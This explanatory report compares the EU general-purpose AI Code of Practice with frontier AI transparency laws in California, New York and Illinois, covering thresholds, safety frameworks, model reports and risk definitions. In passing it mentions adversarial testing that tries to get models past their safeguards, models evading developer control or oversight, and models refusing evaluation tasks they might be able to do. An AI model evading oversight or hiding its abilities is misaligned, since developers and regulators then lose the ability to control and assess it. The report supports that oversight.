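# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI compared with US frontier AI transparency laws

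## The two sets of rules and whom they bind

The European Union and three US states regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly in every member state. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a company can comply with the Act's rules for these models. California followed with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that repeat much of California's wording.

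The EU and US rules address much the same dangers, namely that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into computer systems or escapes its developer's control. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety plan and follow it, while the EU rules specify more of what the plan must contain and what a company must do before it puts the model on the market. How much these extra requirements add in practice depends partly on whether anyone outside the company can check that it meets them.

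### Models, evaluations and training compute

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to handle many kinds of task. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can draft a letter, repair a program or summarise a contract, though they weren't built specifically for any of those jobs. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. California's statute uses the term "foundation model" for nearly the same thing.

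The EU Code covers AI models, and other parts of the AI Act cover the systems built around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines a model with an interface, filters and tools such as web search. Developers who follow the Code must still consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might ask it laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of trained virologists, or give it access to a deliberately vulnerable computer network and see whether it breaks in. In adversarial testing, they try to prompt it into bypassing its safeguards. The results are evidence about risk, not a direct measure of harm, since a model that answers virology questions well may still be of little use to someone without a laboratory.

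Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, so developers split the work among many chips. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^26 in about 116 days and 10^25 in under twelve. Lawmakers like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. But better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to different levels of ability from one year to the next.

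### The EU: duties in the Act, proof through the Code

The five relevant articles of the AI Act apply to a "provider", which here means the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

- Article 51 creates a special class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
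- Article 52 obliges the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also place a model in the class on its own initiative.
- Article 53 covers every general-purpose model, with some relief for open-source ones. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
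- Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.
- Article 56 has the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, encourage the drafting of codes of practice.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 is short and does not specify how many tests to run, when to run them or what to write down. The Code provides that detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers in the systemic-risk class. This last chapter, hereafter "the Code", compares most closely with SB 53.

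On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with input from many stakeholders. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A company that signs (a "signatory") can therefore cite its adherence when the AI Office asks how it complies. According to the Commission, this carries a lighter administrative burden and gives more legal certainty than other methods of proof.

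The Code's objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption of conformity, which Article 55 reserves for companies that follow a European harmonised standard. So the AI Office could in principle accept that a signatory had followed the Code and still find that it had breached Article 55. A company could also depart from the Code and comply by some other route, because the binding duty lies in the Act.

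A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission can investigate and fine it. It must demonstrate what the Act calls alternative adequate means of compliance. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest, for example, a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and warn that non-signers may receive more requests for information. A company that stays out therefore avoids the Code's commitments but will probably still have to explain how its own measures compare with them.

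As of August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. The count is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter affects, because a firm with modest models can sign the whole Code even if that chapter does not apply to it. The signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep their interpretations of the Code consistent.

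Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it has made the same commitments on severe risk as Google but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. When xAI announced the decision in July 2025, it called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation.

Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some merit, since the Code has commitments on written safety frameworks and outside evaluators, and Article 55 mentions neither. But Article 55 does require evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and any code has to include concrete measures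 to meet that requirement.

### California: SB 53

SB 53 is a statute, so the companies it covers must comply. It is best compared with the AI Act and the Code together, because comparing it with the Code alone would make the EU's rules look more optional than they are.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in the legal archive AGORA, classifies companies by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

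SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including capability thresholds, third-party assessment and the security of unreleased models. Large developers must review the framework every year, publish any material change within 30 days with a justification, and send California's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report at release, report critical safety incidents within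 15 days, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. "Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's "systemic risk" and covers only risks of mass casualties or very large damage.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's. The New York State Senate's text of the bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics for the framework.

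New York's law differs from California's mostly in administration. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers share its costs. They must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, and may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without one.

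New York does not require an audit. The act the legislature originally passed included an audit requirement, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes its removal to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

Illinois requires independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied.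 The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The GW Regulatory Studies Center observed in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that no other US jurisdiction imposed such a requirement.

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The quality of that framework is mostly outside the audit's scope, so a company whose framework promised little could get a clean report by following it.

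California has since started to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) that Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. Neither bill, as reported, requires a frontier developer to commission an audit, whereas the Illinois law does. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, discusses them alongside the Illinois law.

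### Two companies

Two hypothetical developers both sell their models in California and the EU. Company A trained its model with 3×10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year. Company B used 4×10^25 operations and earns $200 million a year.

Company A used thirty times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and three times California's threshold, and its revenue is four times the $500 million threshold, so all the rules apply to it. Company B used four times the EU's compute threshold but only 40% of California's, so the EU treats it as a provider of a model with systemic risk, while SB 53 does not apply to it.

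| Duties | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Yes | Yes |
| EU, Article 55: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, every frontier developer: basic transparency report, incident reports | Yes | No |
| SB 53, large frontier developers: published framework, risk summaries | Yes | No |
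| Illinois, from 2028: annual independent audit | Yes | No |

New York's law would treat the two companies as California's does. The EU column assumes that neither company persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. Revenue is not part of the EU's test, but the Code allows simplified compliance for small and mid-sized companies, so Company B might have less to report if it is small enough.

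Company B would become a frontier developer under California's law if it used another 7×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to improve the same model, bringing the total to 1.1×10^26. It would then have to publish the basic transparency report and file the 15-day incident reports, but with $200 million in revenue it would not have to publish a safety framework. If a company with $2 billion in revenue then bought it, the statute would count the parent's revenue too, and Company B would have to publish a framework from the following year at the latest.

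The revenue test can also miss well-funded companies. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little can train a model far above 10^26 operations without becoming a "large" frontier developer. Legislators seem to have expected problems with these thresholds. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the aim of capturing well-resourced companies under "large frontier developer". In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without reopening the whole regulation.

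The EU rules cover more developers than the US laws because their compute threshold is ten times lower and they have no exemption for companies with modest revenue. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, but they can only estimate its training compute. The EU relies first on companies to notify the Commission, which can also designate a model itself as a backstop. California has the same difficulty verifying compute at its higher threshold, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

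### Disclosure and prescription

A disclosure-centred law lets developers choose their own practices but requires them to state those practices and follow them, while a prescriptive law requires particular steps or outcomes.

SB 53 as signed relies largely on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues write that it leaves frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the claims. They present this as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to firmer rules. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey makes a related argument that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive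 rules can follow. The weakness, which the Illinois audit exposes, is that a developer can comply by describing an undemanding approach to all ten topics and sticking to it.

The Code mixes the two kinds of law. A signatory defines its own risk tiers, the measurable levels of capability that it links to required safeguards, and writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which resembles California's approach. But it must also complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, regardless of its framework's terms, and reassess the framework at least every twelve months. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

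The Code also requires the framework itself to be "state-of-the-art", meaning at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. This is probably the most important prescriptive element, since it gives the AI Office grounds to object to a weak framework even if the developer follows it fully. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide where the forefront is.

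California may soon require more than disclosure. In November 2026, Governor Newsom announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. If the state adopts such standards, "disclosure-centred" will still describe SB 53 as Newsom signed it, but no longer California's rules as a whole.

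## The documents a developer must write, and who may read them

A large developer that sells its models in both California and the EU has to write two kinds of safety document for each jurisdiction. One is a safety framework, which covers the whole company and explains how it assesses and manages severe risks. The other covers a single model and is called a Model Report in the EU and a transparency report in California.

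Signatories of the Code give the AI Office complete copies of these documents in confidence and sometimes publish a summary, while developers covered by SB 53 publish their documents online and send the state very little in private.

### The framework under the Code

Measure 1.1 of the Code, in the final text that the European Commission hosts, requires a general description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk and how it plans to do so. The framework must also contain:

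- the trigger points at which the company will run extra, lighter tests on a model, and its reasons for choosing them
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers, and the safeguards it would need at each tier
- a forecast of when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far
- any process by which governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model
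- the division of responsibility for risk inside the company
- the process for updating the framework

A company can define its trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development or the range of people with access. For example, it might test a model every time the training compute doubles. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation, because their purpose is to show when the company should examine the model more closely. If the results are worrying, the company must widen its assessment or run a complete one.

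SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's forecasts. Suppose a company has defined four tiers for biological risk and its best model has reached the second. Under the Code, the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model in the third tier, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution, and explain its assumptions. This gives the AI Office advance notice of when the company will need stricter safeguards. A regulator can also check the estimate against later events, which is possible for few other parts of a framework, although a forecast as vague as "some time in the next five years" will be hard to prove wrong.

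A signatory must confirm its framework, by obtaining the approvals its own governance rules require, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model is in the systemic-risk class. The AI Act allows two weeks for that notification, so the framework is due at most six weeks after the model crosses the compute threshold, even if training is still under way. If the company releases the model sooner, the Code's separate deadline of two weeks before release may come first. SB 53 sets no such date, but its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train a large enough model, so the duty to publish a framework seems to apply from the start of training.

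Measure 1.3 requires the company to reassess its framework every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it. The Code's examples of such grounds include safeguards becoming less effective and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model from another company.

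The assessment covers whether the framework suits the company's models as they are and as it expects them to be over the next year. It also covers whether the company has followed the framework. The company must record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence to the Framework" and make a plan to fix anything likely to cause another lapse.

Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access only to the framework and its updates, within five business days of confirmation. It does not mention the assessment, which records lapses that a regulator would presumably like to see. Each update comes with a changelog explaining what changed and why, which may reveal some of the lapses. The AI Office would probably have to ask for the rest. Measure 10.1 helps, since it requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions on risk and produce the evidence on request.

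### Ten topics in California

California's SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also convened a working group, and legislators wrote SB 53 to implement its report. A bill analysis from the California Legislature described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The law makes an existing practice compulsory. According to its findings, in the copy held by AGORA, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

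A large frontier developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
2. defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
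5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens
10. managing the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

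The Code also covers most of these subjects, but the rules differ in what a company has to write about each one. Summaries can leave out these differences and make the rules look almost identical.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks". A company could probably satisfy this by writing that it reviews its test results and selects safeguards case by case. The Code requires the framework to set out the safeguards the company would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", so the company has to name them before it knows how capable its next model will be. But the Code only requires a "high-level description", so a phrase like "stronger access controls" might be enough. In GovAI's October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, experts in AI safety,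 governance and biosecurity recommended mapping each capability threshold to a named response, which suggests that the Code does not already ensure this.

The two texts are closer on reviewing the framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year, and the Code sets the same interval. The Code also lists what the review must examine, including the company's own lapses. Under SB 53, a developer could meet its duty with a short meeting that concluded no change was necessary.

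On governance, SB 53 has one line, the ninth topic. The Code has a whole commitment.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides the work of managing systemic risk into four roles. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises the company's risk management.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research and product development manage the risks that their own work creates, and pass specific duties down to their managers.
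- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work and conducts assessments. This person may not also run the parts of the business that create the risk, such as research or product development.
- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the company's measures are adequate.

Banks have long used a similar structure. The second and third roles are separate because a head of product who has promised a launch date has an incentive to find a borderline test result reassuring. A risk officer with no product to launch has less incentive to do so, although both may answer to the same chief executive.

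The Code does not strictly require this separation and lets companies allocate the roles to suit their structure. The four-part arrangement is a safe harbour, so a company that adopts it doesn't have to argue that a different arrangement is as good. The safe harbour is looser for small and mid-sized companies, which can give oversight to a single board member and let the executive who monitors risk also run research or product development.

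Measure 8.2 requires the board and executives to make sure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team can't test a large model thoroughly without a share of the chips that the research teams also want. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". Its example signs include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities. SB 53 prohibits retaliation, whereas the Code treats its absence only as an indicator. EU whistleblower law applies separately, and the Code doesn't change it.

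The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, addresses uncertainty about how much of this a company has to do. It examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It analyses the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, and applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has practical effect). It also compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

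A checklist makes the formal side of Commitment 8 easier to verify. The framework must describe who is responsible for what, so the AI Office can find out whether there is a risk officer and whether that person also runs product development. It is much harder to tell from an organisation chart whether the risk officer could delay a launch. The best documentary evidence of that is likely to be in the Model Report, which must describe how the company decided to go ahead.

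### The report on a single model

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report for each new model by the time it places the model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify the contents.

| Measure | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Architecture, training method and data, capabilities, expected uses, the versions on offer, the principles the model should follow and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) |
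| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision |
| 7.3 Evidence | The risk analysis, all relevant evaluation results and how the company obtained them, safeguards and their limits, and plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers |
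| 7.5 Wider changes | Developments that could alter the risk landscape, such as a new architecture or reasoning that humans find harder to read |

Measure 7.2 requires a company to justify releasing its model and to state the conditions that would undermine that justification. The conditions may be more useful to a regulator than the justification. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe to release because a novice couldn't use its biology advice without laboratory training. It would then have to name what would undermine that argument, such as a new software tool that guides a novice through the laboratory work. If such a tool appears, the company has to revise its report, and the AI Office can hold the company to its own condition.

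Measure 7.3 requires more raw material than developers usually publish. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must explain the tasks, the scoring, how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, and any comparison with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

Samples of a model's test attempts can show why it failed, which its score doesn't. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because a tool in the test environment was broken, or because it refused to try. But if a broken tool spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random samples would include at least one spoiled attempt only 41% of the time, compared with over 99% for fifty samples. The Code addresses this by requiring the company to supply a "sufficiently large number" of random samples if the AI Office asks.

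The six-month plans cover the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model further, how future versions may differ, and any new safeguards. They are high-level and, as a recital in the Code acknowledges, may change. Still, few companies would publish them, because competitors would be most interested in reading them.

SB 53's transparency report is much shorter. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. All of this could fit on one page. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far it involved third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The statute sets no minimum length for these summaries and encourages, but does not require, disclosures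 that match industry best practice. A developer can put everything in a system card, the document many developers already publish with a new model.

The two reports also differ in when they must be updated. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must also update its Model Report when something outside the model undermines the case for releasing it.

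A company might release a model in January after its tests suggest that the model is little help with a difficult step in virology, and in May outside researchers might publish a way of prompting it that gets much better answers. SB 53 would not require a new transparency report because the model hasn't changed, although the company might break the law's ban on misleading statements if it kept repeating the old conclusion. The EU Code would require a signatory to update its Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update.

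The Code also requires a company to update its reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip a model's update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing reference model.

These requirements do not let the AI Office approve a model in advance. The company can deliver the report on the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in the risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore receive the evaluation results about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

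### Models used only inside the company

California's SB 53 covers the risks of using models internally more directly than the Code does. Developers often use a new model in their own research before they release it, and the internal version may have fewer restrictions than the public one. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of the catastrophic risks of this internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and communicate in writing.

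The office must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. They are the closest thing in SB 53 to the Code's private reporting, but they contain far less, because the developer sends only a summary and keeps the assessment. The word "any" may also weaken the duty, since a company that carried out no assessment during the quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. But its published framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, and if that framework promised regular assessments, repeatedly having nothing to summarise would be hard to reconcile with it.

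It is unclear what the office will do with the summaries. SB 53 requires it to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but doesn't require it to review internal-use summaries.

The Code applies to a model's whole life, including its development before release, and a signatory's framework must take into account models it uses but has not placed on the market. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the duty to submit a Model Report arises when the company places a model on the market. If a company kept a powerful model for its own staff, the AI Office might learn of the model only through the framework, another model's report or a direct request, while California should get a summary within a few months.

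### Confidential copies and public copies

The table shows who can read each document without making a special request.

| Document | AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework | Complete | No special access | Summary, where necessary |
| EU Model Report | Complete, except where national security law requires redactions | No special access | Summary, where necessary |
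| SB 53 framework | Published version | Published version | Published version, with any redactions explained |
| SB 53 transparency report | Published version | Published version | Published version, with summaries of risk assessments |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | No | Yes | No |

The AI Office thus sees far more than any Californian official, but the public generally sees less under the Code than under California's law. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory makes the initial judgement of whether publication is necessary. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. The measure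 sets no deadline for publication. If a summary is missing, readers can't tell whether the company thought it unnecessary, qualified for an exemption or broke its commitment.

California requires publication whether or not anyone decides it is necessary. A developer can redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that something is missing and get some idea of why, which Measure 10.2 does not guarantee for an EU summary. This advantage is greatest for the framework, because the developer must publish the document itself rather than a summary. For individual models, SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments,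 and a summary can leave out an awkward result without any redaction mark.

Some information is better kept private. Full results from biological tests could show an attacker which steps a model helps with, and a detailed account of a company's security would help anyone trying to steal its models. Developers may also be more candid with a regulator than with their competitors and the press. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send to the AI Office, but outsiders then have to trust the AI Office to read the documents carefully and act on them.

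For the largest companies, the two systems partly compensate for each other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework it maintains under the Code. It covers weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so people in California can read about manipulation even though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list it as a cause. OpenAI probably found it simpler to write one public document than two.

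Nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can tell how much the full EU framework adds to the public one. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI leaves a practice out of the document it designates under SB 53, the duty to comply with the framework probably doesn't cover it. The ban on materially misleading statements about risk management would still apply to what OpenAI publishes elsewhere.

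Only the EU rules apply to Company B, the smaller hypothetical developer from the previous section, so this overlap doesn't arise. If it signed the Code, the AI Office would get its complete framework and Model Report, but the public would have no right to anything beyond the summaries in Measure 10.2.

Public documents are useful to people who have no power to demand more, such as the test results behind a summary. A researcher can compare several companies' thresholds, and an employee who knows that a published claim is false can report it. Journalists can notice when a company weakens a promise, because the company has to publish and justify the change. Publication also helps competitors learn from each other. This matters in the EU too, because the Code expects signatories to match the state of the art, which they can hardly do if everybody's methods are secret.

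The AI Office has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Measure 10.1 lists some of the documentation signatories must have ready for such a request, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, its evaluations and its safeguards. They must keep it for at least ten years after releasing the model. If they rely on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method to show that they follow the Code, they must also be able to justify choosing it.

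The AI Office may still find the documents hard to compare. GovAI found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, and that regulators can see little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings. A regulator with two complete Model Reports may therefore be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. The AI Office could issue guidance on such a format, or the drafters could add it when they revise the Code.

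In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the broader complaint that the Code lists the stages at which a company must disclose information but leaves the company to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. Judgements about values can then pass for technical details. One example is the testing of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted refusals as successes on the assumption that a model that declines a dangerous task could have done it. A model that solves 20 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails 50 scores 50% if refusals count as successes and 20% if they count as failures. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but Martino Lena objects that nothing in the published document distinguishes that choice from a purely technical decision.

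This complaint is only partly fair to the Code. Measure 7.3 requires companies to explain how they scored their evaluations, so the AI Office should be able to find out how a signatory treated refusals and ask why. But it would first have to notice that choice among hundreds of pages, and do the same for every other company. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements arise, and that each company explain its decision at every point. Companies could still decide as they liked, but their answers would be easier to compare, and outsiders would at least know what the AI Office had asked because the list would be public.

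## Assessing a model's risks

A Model Report records the results of a risk assessment. The Code specifies most of the steps in that assessment, while SB 53 leaves them to the developer. The EU and California also define the risks differently.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

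California does set a minimum. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

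- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a risk must both meet the threshold and involve one of the listed causes. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, lists the causes as alternatives to the threshold, which makes the definition look much broader than it is. The statute also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form outside an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

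Some invented cases show where the definitions part.

| Case | Systemic risk in the EU? | Catastrophic risk in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A model coaches a novice through releasing a pathogen, and 200 people die | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent attacks a power grid without supervision and does $3 billion of damage | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal gang directs the model through the same attack step by step | Yes | Probably not, because people supervised it |
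| A model steals $5 million from each of 300 companies in separate attacks | Probably | Probably not, because no single incident exceeds $1 billion |
| A model runs a persuasion campaign that distorts a national election | Yes | No, unless it also causes the deaths or damage |

The gang is the most important of these cases because it's closest to what already happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. SB 53 covers such an attack only if it happens without meaningful human supervision, and the law's definitions don't specify how much supervision is meaningful.

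### Four compulsory risks and an open search

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines in the final text published by the European Commission:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to get or use a weapon
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
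- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks that the model makes possible, for example by automating the search for software vulnerabilities
- harmful manipulation, which is the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The company must then list other possible systemic risks under the five headings in the Act's definition (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), drawing on the Code's long set of examples. The examples include threats to privacy, democratic processes, the environment and non-human welfare, as well as concentration of power and sexual images of children. The company must also consider what it knows about similar models and information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers.

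Next the provider decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A risk must meet all three elements of the Act's definition, and the provider also considers six other characteristics, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

A company has a lot of discretion over which risks it drops. It might list sexual images of children as a possible risk, conclude that much weaker models can already produce them, and drop the risk because it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Model Report must describe how the company identified risks, so the AI Office could question this reasoning, but the public might never learn that the company had considered the risk.

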